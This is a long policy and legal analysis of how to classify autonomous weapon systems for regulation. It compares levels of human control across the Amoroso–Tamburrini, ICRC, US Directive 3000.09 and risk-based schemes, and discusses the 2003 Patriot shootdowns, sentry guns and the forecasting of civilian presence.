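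The policy is changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, CSIS reports. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary a week later to ask how he would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and recommended tightening the categories, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous with supervised weapons.

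The department's thinking about targeting has already moved down the scale of human control. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is L4. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", which would be L5. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present.

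*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli, Floridi and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent proposal that uses no lists. It adapts a framework that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses to assess risk. The factors that contribute to a weapon's risk, and how they interact, determine its place on a matrix of likelihood and severity. A forum of governments and other interested parties would deliberate about how much risk the community is willing to accept, then set thresholds for tolerable risk on the matrix.

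Every weapon has a place on the matrix under this proposal, so none is unlisted. Assessors would ask how likely the road munition is to hit a civilian vehicle and how bad that would be, then compare the resulting risk with the threshold. This could handle the case of the commander near the village better than the strict default does, if the assessors also consider what she would fire instead. But the method needs an estimate of likelihood, and the prudential argument rests on the claim that nobody has a good estimate for new weapons in new surroundings. The estimates are qualitative, which makes the method usable with poor data but gives an optimistic government more room to rate risks as low. Blanchard and colleagues themselves see a serious difficulty in defining the global community whose tolerance for risk should count.

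| Scheme | What happens to an unlisted case | Who can allow less human control |
|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | L1 or L2 applies | States, by agreeing on an exception |
| ICRC, 2021 | Permitted within limits, unless it is unpredictable or targets people | The state using the weapon, as long as it keeps within the limits |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Senior review before development and before fielding | US defence officials |
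| Blanchard and colleagues | Assessment of likelihood and severity | The forum that sets the risk thresholds |

The schemes also differ in what a state may do while it waits for an answer. Under the Amoroso and Tamburrini rule, it can use the road munition immediately with an operator choosing the vehicles, and negotiate about the rest. Under the ICRC's rules, it need not wait if it is satisfied that it meets the limits. Under the American directive, it must wait until the officials have signed, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive their review, though not the legal one, when the military need is urgent. A risk-based treaty would need an interim rule, because a state could otherwise field the weapon while the forum was still discussing the threshold. The cautious choice would be a rule very like L1 or L2.

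## Classifying the target and the task

For every exception to their suggested default, Amoroso and Tamburrini first consider what they call "what properties", which are whether the weapon's task is defensive or offensive, whether its targeting is deliberate or dynamic, and whether it attacks people, things with people in them, or empty objects. A weapon used only to defend against materiel may operate at L4, under a supervisor with a veto. Deliberate targeting may take place at L3, where a human approves each target. Weapons that attack people or crewed vehicles may also operate at L3, but only in fully structured surroundings such as the high seas or a desert without civilians. Everything else stays at L1 or L2.

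### Defence and attack

The paper's examples for L4 are Iron Dome; Phalanx, a gun that American warships carry against incoming missiles; and MANTIS, a German gun system that protects bases from rockets and shells. According to the paper, nobody has challenged the autonomy of such systems in international forums.

The familiar reasons for accepting less control here are that the crew has no time to approve each shot and that there is little to judge about an incoming shell.

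Neither reason depends on the word "defensive", and the word makes no legal difference. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the main rules on attacks, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that every strike by an autonomous weapon must comply with all those rules. A sentry gun that shoots people who approach a border is defensive in any ordinary sense, and the proposal excludes it from L4 only because it targets people.

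Governments can stretch the category of defensive weapons. An anti-missile battery that follows an armoured division protects the division and so helps it advance. A munition that searches for and attacks enemy radars protects the bombers behind it. If protecting one's own forces is enough to make a weapon defensive, most weapons are defensive some of the time.

A narrower test would consider only the engagement and allow the weapon to fire only at an object that is already attacking something. The battery behind the armoured division passes this test and the radar hunter fails it, whichever side started the war. That seems the right result if the aim is control over each use of force. The test will not satisfy people who worry that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start, since good defences make invading less risky. It also assumes that the crew can tell when an object is attacking,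 which the crews of three American missile batteries could not do in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile system was assigned to stop short-range ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. Officially, its task was exclusively anti-materiel defence, but Patriot missiles killed three allied aircrew in two incidents.

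Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado instantly.

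The inquiry found a long list of contributory factors:

- The criteria in the Patriot computer were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado beginning its descent fitted them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. The battery, for its part, had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
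- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

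On 2 April two Patriot batteries mistook an American F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but that the public summary of the investigation gave no details.

Raising the required control by one level, so that the crew had to approve the shot, would have changed little for the Tornado because the crew would have approved. Sharkey uses these incidents as his example of what goes wrong at L4, and the Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". But in the British account of the Tornado, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, which is closer to L3. Better target criteria, or a working IFF, might have saved the aircraft at either level.

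The error rate also depends on the denominator. In thirty days, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is about one mistaken engagement per 20,000 sorties, but nearly one in five of the eleven engagements was against a friendly aircraft. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate per sortie produces a high share of wrong targets. The Board thought the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war.

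The word "exclusively" needs the most care in writing an exception. Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crew shot down the Tornado under an additional permission to defend themselves. An exception for "missile defence" would probably have covered both functions without anyone examining the second. It would be safer to list the objects a weapon may engage, the criteria by which it recognises them, and whatever else in the area might meet those criteria.

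The label can also shape how operators are trained and leave them less prepared for other targets. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing that said Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

Having a human fire the missile also did not ensure that anyone was held accountable. US Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and nobody faced charges or discipline. White's father, a former combat pilot, said of the men who had killed his son, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," according to a *Washington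 Post* report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

None of this is a good reason to abolish the exception. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements were clear successes and one was a probable success, and the missiles caused no coalition casualties. The Board wanted to keep the system, but with more operator involvement and control.

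### Planned targets and targets that turn up

Amoroso and Tamburrini allow L3 for deliberate targeting because humans have already chosen the target during planning, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed that would affect the lawfulness of the attack. This division of labour is sensible because planners have time, maps and legal advisers, while the operator has a live picture. When a target appears during the operation, planners haven't assessed it, so the operator has to select it at L1 or L2.

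It is hard to decide when planners have identified a target. "Destroy the radar at these coordinates" is a deliberate attack. "Destroy any radar in the valley" specifies a type of target but not which radar to attack. "Destroy the mobile radar that drove into the valley last night" falls between the two, because the planners have a particular radar in mind but the weapon will attack whatever matches the radar's description. If naming a type counted as identifying a target, a commander could turn any dynamic attack into a deliberate one by putting the type on a list. The exception therefore makes sense only if planners have picked out individual objects.

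The L3 rule is then a fairly small concession. Software that finds an object humans have already chosen does little selecting of its own, and the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a pre-defined target. The rule may even add some control, because it requires an operator to look again before impact. The scale does not require this for a conventional missile fired at a building, which is at L1 because a human chose the building and launched the missile.

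The value of the second look depends on what the operator can see. Suppose planners have chosen a hotel because enemy troops are sleeping in it, but the troops may have left by the time the weapon arrives. A camera image that matches the planning photograph confirms that the building is the hotel, but the operator also needs to know whether soldiers are still inside. The same problem arises if planners chose a bridge because an enemy column was about to cross it. If the column has already crossed, the bridge looks the same and destroying it may achieve nothing.

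The ICRC paper argues, quoting an International Law Association study, that classifying objects sweepingly or in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". A plan to destroy a warship may stay valid for weeks, but one to destroy a requisitioned bus may be out of date within an hour. A rule that allowed L3 for all deliberate targeting would ignore this difference. A better rule might require planners to record why each object is a lawful target and what would make it stop being one, so that the operator knows what to check.

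### Who is inside the target

The proposal distinguishes combatants, crewed vehicles and inhabited military objects from uninhabited vehicles and objects. It requires more control over attacks on the first group for two reasons. One is the argument from dignity, that a moral agent should decide whether a person dies. The other is that the law forbids attacking anyone who is *hors de combat*, that is, out of the fight because they are surrendering, unconscious or otherwise defenceless through wounds or sickness. At L3 somebody can check for this before the weapon fires, whereas a supervisor at L4 might notice too late. The question never arises for Phalanx because its targets are missiles, which cannot surrender.

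The ICRC would instead ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by people's presence, or whose target profile (the pattern of shape, heat, sound or movement that sets off a strike) represents people. A tank's profile counts as representing an object, even though there is a crew inside. The ICRC's examples of objects that an autonomous weapon might still attack include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. Under its scheme, a weapon could not select a sentry on the quay, but could select and sink a frigate with two hundred sailors on board, subject to supervision and limits on place and time.

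This seems absurd if the wrong lies in killing people whom no human has decided to kill, since the sailors die that way too. It makes more sense if the aim is to avoid attacking protected people and things. A frigate remains a military object whoever is on board, while the sentry may drop his rifle and raise his hands at any moment. But a tank crew can also surrender, and a target profile based on hull shape will not detect someone waving from the hatch. The argument from dignity therefore supports the Italian authors' line, and the argument from distinction supports most of the ICRC's.

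| Target | Amoroso and Tamburrini | ICRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier on foot | L1 or L2; L3 in fully structured surroundings | No autonomous attack |
| Crewed tank | L1 or L2; L3 if planned or in fully structured surroundings | Autonomous attack allowed within limits |
| Incoming missile | L4 | Autonomous attack allowed within limits |
| Uncrewed military vehicle, in an offensive | L1 or L2; L3 if planned | Autonomous attack allowed within limits |
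| Civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned | L1 or L2; L3 if planned | No autonomous attack |

In the Italian column, it is unclear whether a planned attack on a named person in a city may take place at L3, because the exception for deliberate targeting does not mention the type of target, while the exception for attacks on people requires structured surroundings. The table uses the stricter reading. The exception for structured surroundings mentions only people and crewed targets, so read literally, it requires more control over an attack on an unoccupied truck in a desert than over an attack on an occupied one. This is presumably an oversight.

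Attackers may also find it hard to tell whether a target is occupied. A computer had classified the Tornado, which had people aboard, as a missile. Armies could build crewed and uncrewed versions of the same vehicle, and would have good reason to make them look alike. Under a prudential policy, attackers would naturally presume that a vehicle has people in it unless they have evidence that it does not.

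### Objects that are military by nature

The ICRC's tolerance for attacks on crewed vehicles rests on the distinction in Additional Protocol I between military objectives and civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The protocol treats all other objects as civilian.

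A tank or a military radar contributes by its *nature*, because it is made for military use. A hill may contribute by its *location*. A hotel contributes by its *use* while troops are staying in it, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross contributes by its *purpose*, meaning its intended future use. Hills, hotels and bridges are civilian objects until circumstances make them military objectives, and they can become civilian again. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the protocol presumes that it is civilian.

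Software matches a fixed description, so it works best when the objects that fit the description are consistently lawful targets. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is not very likely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine. But if enemy soldiers are driving utility trucks, a weapon that targets such trucks may well hit one full of fleeing civilians. An object's purpose is even harder to classify, because it depends on the enemy's intentions, which sensors can't measure.

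In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to write this distinction into the elements of an instrument that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was drafting. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. The first would restrict the use of these weapons "to military objectives by nature". The second would prohibit developing or using weapons that respond to "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC had recommended both ideas in 2021, and earlier versions of the chair's draft had contained the first as late as December 2025.

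The ICRC wanted to put the restriction in the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control. On this view, limiting what a weapon may attack is one way people control it. This is close to the reasoning behind the differentiated approach, although the ICRC uses the type of target to decide whether autonomy is allowed at all, while Amoroso and Tamburrini use it to set the level of human control required.

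The restriction is practical for a treaty because lawyers and engineers can check whether each of a weapon's target profiles describes something inherently military before anyone deploys it, without having to predict the battle. The munition in the last section's example, which patrols a road and attacks uncrewed supply vehicles, would probably pass if the enemy had built the vehicles for its army, and fail if they were converted delivery vans.

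Armed forces may object that this favours enemies who fight from civilian vehicles, since autonomous weapons could attack a regular army's tanks but not a militia's pick-up trucks. The ICRC can reply that armed forces could still attack the militia with other weapons, and that its trucks are the targets that software is most likely to confuse with civilian vehicles.

The restriction also covers only part of the legal test. A tank meets the first condition wherever it is, but destroying it must still offer a definite advantage at the time, and destroying a broken-down tank far behind the front may offer none. The nature of the target does not settle whether an attack is proportionate either. Some military vehicles, such as armoured ambulances, are protected. An armoured ambulance may have the same hull as a troop carrier, so a profile based on the hull would fit both.

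### A bright line at human targets

The ICRC's other proposal is to ban weapons that target people directly, with no exceptions. The ICRC's legal argument is that a person's status can change quickly and sensors can register little of the change. States have no agreed gesture of surrender. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that treat it as an offer to talk. A soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to aim.

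Civilians raise a similar problem. Someone who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps their protection, but someone who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as they take part in the fighting, even though the two may move identically. Weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors if used in swarms or otherwise on a large scale, and this could violate the ban on denying quarter. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

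The August working paper also describes dangers outside war. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might obtain them too. These dangers help explain why the ICRC wants a complete ban rather than a rule that depends on the setting. A weapon that can recognise people in an empty desert can also recognise them in a city, and whoever buys it may not respect the conditions under which states allowed it.

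Opponents of a ban can reply that combatants are lawful targets. A commander may use artillery to kill enemy soldiers who have not surrendered, including those who are asleep or retreating, even though a shell also cannot detect a white flag. If she may shell a trench, it is not obvious why she should be barred from sending munitions that seek out the soldiers in it. The ICRC describes its proposals as additional and complementary to IHL, and does not claim that existing law already forbids every such attack.

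The artillery comparison is weakest when a machine kills long after the human decision, because soldiers may surrender in the meantime. This is a strong objection to weapons that search for a long time, but it has little force against a munition that strikes seconds after launch. It therefore supports a limit on search time at least as well as a ban on targeting people.

Supporters also point to anti-personnel mines, which states banned in a 1997 convention even though the soldiers who might step on them were lawful targets. But by then mines had a long record of killing civilians, and a mine can remain dangerous for years after a war. An autonomous munition that disables itself within the hour would not pose that lasting danger, and it has no comparable record of killing civilians. The ICRC wants states to act before such a record accumulates.

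Blinding lasers are a closer precedent. In 1995, before armies had used them widely, states prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, and they did so to protect soldiers as well as civilians. The law therefore already rules out some ways of harming people whom it allows armies to kill, so the lawfulness of killing combatants by other means does not show that killing them with autonomous weapons should be lawful. Opponents can still say that permanent blindness is a specific and terrible injury, while a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon is harmed no more than one killed by a shell. To answer that, supporters need either the argument from dignity or good evidence that the weapons would often kill people who were trying to surrender.

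The two schemes disagree less about soldiers in the open than about the crews of tanks and warships. Both reject L4 and L5 against people. Amoroso and Tamburrini read the ICRC's 2021 position as requiring L1 or L2, but an L3 weapon waits for a human to approve each target, so it is not autonomous in the ICRC's sense. The ICRC's ban may therefore leave room for L3, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow against people in fully structured surroundings.

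States have not agreed on which targets to prohibit. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the GGE's final session on 1 September, says that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people, but that this could wait for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report adopted at the session left out an earlier reference to ethical considerations. That omission gives the argument from dignity less support. In November the CCW's review conference agreed on two more years of work on an instrument, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC again called for a ban on systems that directly target humans.

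## Classifying the environment and the presence of civilians

In Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, software may select an enemy soldier for a human to approve (L3) in an empty desert but not in a city. A bridge rule describes this difference through its "where properties", which cover how the surroundings change, whether hostile autonomous systems are active there, and whether civilians, civilian objects or friendly forces are present.

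At L3, the operator approves every target, even in the desert. The environment still matters because people approve a machine's suggestions too easily, and a careless approval can do less harm where there are no civilians.

### What makes an environment structured

The two authors do not define a "fully structured" environment beyond their examples of the high seas and empty deserts. Their list of where properties suggests four conditions:

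- There are no civilians or civilian objects where the weapon's effects could reach them.
- The attacker knows where friendly forces are.
- The enemy has no autonomous systems there that might react to the weapon in ways nobody has tested.
- The situation changes slowly compared with the time between the human's decision and the strike.

An environment can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A patch of ocean may have no civilians but many enemy drones. A village where everyone is asleep changes slowly but is full of civilians.

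Whether change counts as slow also depends on the weapon. A fishing boat moving at 15 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in twenty minutes. That movement hardly matters for a gun that shoots down a missile within seconds, but it matters a lot for a munition that searches for hours. The same stretch of sea can therefore be a structured environment for the gun but an unstructured one for the munition.

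For defence against missiles and shells at L4, the proposal requires only a "sufficiently" structured scenario. The weaker wording is needed because Iron Dome protects towns, and thousands of people may be beneath an interception. The predictability requirement then applies to the airspace where the system picks its targets. Debris may still hit someone, though the rocket would probably have done more harm. A bridge rule would have to specify whether only the space the weapon searches must be free of civilians, or also the ground where its fragments and missed shots land.

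The wording of the L3 exception has also changed. In the summary of their 2019 working paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini allow L3 for dynamic targeting in structured scenarios, "provided that a human confirms" that no civilians or civilian objects are present. The body of the paper limits the exception to people and crewed targets, and omits the confirmation. The 2021 version adds the word "fully" and also omits the confirmation. States would do well to restore it, because without it nobody is responsible for checking whether civilians or civilian objects are present.

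Amoroso and Tamburrini point to the CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons as a precedent for a weapons rule that depends on place. The protocol prohibits attacking a military objective with air-delivered incendiaries if it is located "within a concentration of civilians". It identifies the places where an attack is forbidden and leaves the rest to general law, whereas the L3 exception identifies the places where less control is acceptable and keeps strict control everywhere else. In a valley with three herders, for example, the protocol's rule would not apply because three herders are hardly a concentration of civilians, but L3 would be ruled out because the valley is not free of civilians.

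### The sentry gun in the demilitarized zone

The authors use a South Korean sentry gun as their example of a weapon that might operate in a fully structured environment. In 2019 they chose the SGR-A1, which reportedly had a fully autonomous mode but had apparently not been switched to it. In 2021 they replaced this example with DoDAAM's Super aEgis II turret, which they describe as patrolling the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas.

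In *killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016), a blog article, the DoDAAM engineer Jungsuk Park explains that the turret originally had an automatic firing system. All the company's customers asked for safeguards because they were afraid the gun might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the firing function and then give a manual command to shoot. According to StrategyPage (2020), it is unclear whether the gun has ever fired on people in automated mode, and the manufacturer can modify most of the safety features on request.

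With the safeguards on, the gun is roughly at L3, because software finds a person and a human decides whether to shoot. Without them it is at L4 or L5, depending on whether anyone is watching. The strip of land in front of the gun is the same in both cases, and under the Italian proposal an empty strip would justify using the gun only with the safeguards on. The rule would therefore forbid using the gun's best-known feature, its ability to fire by itself, against people.

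The demilitarized zone is also probably not fully structured. Fences and mines keep most people out, but the southern half contains a farming village, and North Korean soldiers have defected by crossing the zone. Someone walking south at night might be an infiltrator, a deserter who wants to surrender, or a civilian who is escaping or lost. The few people who enter despite the barriers tend to have strong reasons, such as fear of their own government.

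StrategyPage adds that the "intruder" is usually an animal. A human check is useful if it stops the gun from shooting at deer, but an operator who has dismissed hundreds of deer may not look closely at the next alarm. An operator who has been told that only enemies cross the strip may instead treat any human shape as hostile. L3 was meant to make somebody check whether this particular person is surrendering or wounded, but that operator would be relying on the classification of the place.

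### Other people at sea and in the desert

Amoroso and Tamburrini's other examples have similar problems. Fishing crews, merchant ships and migrants in small boats all use the high seas, and airliners fly over them. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* misidentified an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In deserts there are herders, traders, smugglers and people travelling between wells, and a war may add refugees and aid convoys. Amoroso and Tamburrini can fairly reply that they mean only the parts of the sea and the desert where there are no civilians. But then the labels "high seas" and "desert" are not enough to classify an area, and someone has to examine it.

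An attack can also change the classification of the place where it happens. Suppose a munition hits a warship far from any civilian. Minutes later there may be sailors in the water, whom the law protects as shipwrecked as long as they do not keep fighting. A second munition arriving to finish destroying the ship would enter an environment with many protected people in it. At L3 an operator has a chance to refuse the second strike, if the sensors show the people in the water and not just the hull.

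### An empty area is a forecast

A commander can observe that an area has no civilians in it, but launching a weapon that will search the area for the next hour means relying on a forecast that none will enter.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on area and time. Suppose that civilian objects, such as boats or trucks, enter at random at an average rate of 0.002 per square kilometre per hour. A box of 50 square kilometres then gets 0.1 entries an hour, or one every ten hours on average. If the entries are independent of each other and the rate is constant, the number of entries follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one entry in *t* hours is

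1 − exp(−0.002 × 50 × *t*).

For one hour this is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. For nine hours, the longest that the Harpy NG munition can search, it is 1 − exp(−0.9), or about 59 per cent. The same calculation for smaller and larger boxes gives:

| Area | Chance of an entry in one hour | Chance of an entry in nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km² | 1% | 9% |
| 50 km² | 10% | 59% |
| 500 km² | 63% | more than 99.9% |

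In this model, a commander can run a longer mission in a smaller area. To keep the chance of an entry into the 50 square kilometre box below 1 per cent, she has to limit the mission to about six minutes. In a box a tenth of the size, it can last an hour.

The 59 per cent is the chance that a civilian object enters the box at some point in the nine hours, not the chance that one is there when the weapon strikes or that the weapon hits it. If every boat crosses the box in half an hour, the chance that at least one is inside at any given moment is only about 5 per cent, however long the weapon has been searching. If boats anchor there, that chance rises as the mission goes on. Any harm to the boats also depends on how close they are to the target, how large the warhead is and whether the weapon mistakes them for targets.

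The model leaves out several other things:

- It assumes that the box is empty at the start, so it ignores anyone the attacker has failed to notice.
- People often travel together. If a fishing fleet or a column of refugees arrives as a group, entries are rarer than the model suggests for the same number of vehicles, but many more people are at risk when one happens.
- The rate changes with the hour and the season, and the fighting itself may drive people out of a town into the empty country around it.
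- Most boats and trucks come in across the edge of the box. Making a square box four times as large only doubles the length of its edge, so the risk may grow more slowly with area than the table implies.
- The enemy can react. If it learns that a weapon treats an area as free of civilians, it may move its vehicles in among civilian traffic on a road nearby, or send civilian traffic into the area.

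The rate of entry is the hardest number to obtain. If the true rate were 0.1 entries an hour, as in the illustration, drones watching the whole box for thirty hours would still see nobody about one time in twenty. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of an entry in nine hours is below 1 per cent, the drones would have to watch for about 2,700 hours, nearly four months, without seeing anyone, and the rate would have to stay the same throughout.

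Few armies could do this in a war. They would rely instead on indirect evidence, such as the absence of roads and wells, or of fishing in winter. Such evidence can be good, and may be better than thirty hours of video, but it relies on a judgement about how people live. That judgement is most likely to be wrong when the war has changed their way of life.

### How much uncertainty is acceptable

Requiring certainty would rule out nearly every weapon. In *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control*, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi argues that meaningful control can't require total information, infallibility or the ability to abort an attack at any point. She cites a pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see, relying on sensors and computers to identify it and guide the missile. CNAS says that pilot has meaningful human control.

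Miracchi would define control by what humans may be uncertain about and how uncertain they may be. For a supervised weapon, she asks which unforeseen events between the engagement and the end of the attack are likely enough that a human must be able to intervene. In the illustration, the chance that a civilian object enters the box is less than 0.1 per cent during a thirty-second missile flight and more than 50 per cent during a nine-hour search. On her approach, the need for somebody who can intervene would be far stronger during the search, although the box and the civilians are the same.

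She accepts that people will disagree, partly because of their values, about which kinds of uncertainty are permissible. The philosophers Simpson and Müller discuss a similar problem for machines that fail. They use a "tolerance level" for engineered systems to explain who is responsible for a malfunction. They ask whether the level for killer robots must be strict, and argue that some malfunctions in the use of lethal force could be permissible. A boat sailing into the box is not a malfunction, so a tolerance for faulty weapons would not cover it. States would need a separate tolerance for surroundings that differ from the forecast, which a weapon could far exceed even if it were well within the tolerance for malfunctions.

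### Leaving the choice of context to the commander

Another possibility is to trust commanders to choose the right places. In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, Burri (2018) argues that a targeting decision is not always morally flawed just because a machine made it. One of the objections she answers is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so no program can have good enough rules for killing.

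She answers that the program does not need a complete set of rules, as long as a conscientious officer uses it only where it can identify sufficient conditions for killing permissibly. For example, a munition might attack only ships with the acoustic signature of one class of enemy frigate. It would ignore many other lawful targets, but this would not matter morally as long as everything it did attack was a lawful target. The program also would not need to replace soldiers in all circumstances or plan whole missions.

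Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, quotes this argument and agrees that it shows the weapons are permissible in some circumstances, but finds it "unnecessarily limiting". He thinks moral judgement is hard to codify mainly because people's judgements are inconsistent, so critics who object on this ground demand more of machines than of humans. He may be right about the inconsistency, but a commander, or even a perfectly consistent machine, would still need information on whether a fishing fleet will cross the box tonight.

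Burri sensibly divides the work between the machine, which has to recognise the conditions, and the commander, who has to choose a context in which recognising them is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander can do her part only if she can assess what the weapon is capable of and how the attack will turn out on a given battlefield. They explain what this involves using what Himmelreich calls robust tracking control, which requires that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't.

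An order to bomb a particular compound at a particular time can meet this definition if the weapon is reliable. Himmelreich contrasts this with an order to patrol a large region, out of contact, and engage legitimate targets. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs any particular target there, because in a slightly different situation it would have bombed something else or nothing. She controls only the broader outcome that it bombs some target or none, since without her order it would certainly bomb nothing.

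Amoroso and Tamburrini also require the person controlling a weapon to be confident that her picture of the battlefield is accurate. Because she can't have that confidence when the battlefield is cluttered, they conclude that letting weapons select and attack targets there is incompatible with robust tracking control.

The definition is about what would happen, not what the commander knows, so she might have control without being able to tell. But a commander deciding whether to launch can act only on what she has reason to believe, so the added requirement is reasonable for a rule about deployment. It also defines "structured" more exactly. An environment is structured, for a given weapon and mission, if every situation the commander can't rule out leads to acceptable results.

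Himmelreich does not settle which situations are relevantly similar, so it is unclear what "all" covers in the definition. If a night with one stray fishing boat counts as similar to a night with none, a 10 per cent chance of a boat may be enough to defeat the commander's control. Otherwise, the definition leaves out the risk that caused concern in the first place.

Himmelreich thinks control over a risk is enough to help ground responsibility, a view that does not support the two Italians' position. He compares the officer to the head of a mountain rescue team who orders a dangerous rescue in which a ranger dies. The team leader may not deserve blame but must answer for deciding to take the risk. By the same reasoning, an officer who launches a munition into the illustrative box for nine hours must answer for exposing whoever enters it to danger, even if she had no idea which boat would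 come. Himmelreich adds that any commander can foresee that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would be responsible. It does not show that the officer may launch the weapon, and it may not be enough to convict her, because having to answer for a risk is different from being guilty of a crime. Whether she is convicted depends largely on the mental state that the crime requires. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini listed recklessness beside intent and knowledge, while their 2021 article mentions only intent and knowledge. If recklessness is enough, an officer who knew that the chance of civilians entering was 59 per cent, and did nothing about it, would be at serious risk of conviction. If the court has to find that she knew civilians would be hit, she may well be acquitted.

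### Certifying an environment

States can agree in advance that L3 is acceptable in certain kinds of places, but because they can't know then whether a particular stretch of sea will be empty on a given night, someone on the attacking side has to certify that it will be. The proposal does not specify who that person is.

The commander who orders the attack is the obvious person to classify the environment, since she has the latest information and the legal duty to take precautions, but she also wants the attack to go ahead. An intelligence officer or legal adviser outside the operation would have less reason to be optimistic, but could become a scapegoat. One solution would be for both to sign, the officer for the evidence about the place and the commander for the decision to rely on it. A court would then at least know whom to question and what they had been told.

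The certificate should record the evidence for its conclusion. For a box at sea, this might include how long sensors monitored it, whether they could detect a small wooden boat, where the nearest fishing grounds are and what could arrive before the mission ends. A warring state's declaration that an area is closed is weak evidence that no civilians are there, because crews may ignore the announcement or never hear it. Those crews are still civilians, as are people who stay behind when an army orders a town to evacuate.

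Test results for the weapon cannot fill this gap. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article, criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, and supporters can make the same mistake. A weapon that distinguishes tanks from trucks on a test range may do much worse in a valley where herders pitch tents beside their vehicles. Whoever certifies the valley therefore needs to know which objects and scenes the testers used.

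IHL presumes civilian status in case of doubt for people and objects, but not for areas. By analogy, an attacker who is unsure whether an area is empty should treat it as containing civilians, so L1 or L2 would apply, which fits the prudential default well. But there is always some doubt. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it stated that the presumption applied only where substantial doubt remained after the commander had assessed the information. A bridge rule would have to set how much doubt triggers the presumption, or each state will decide for itself.

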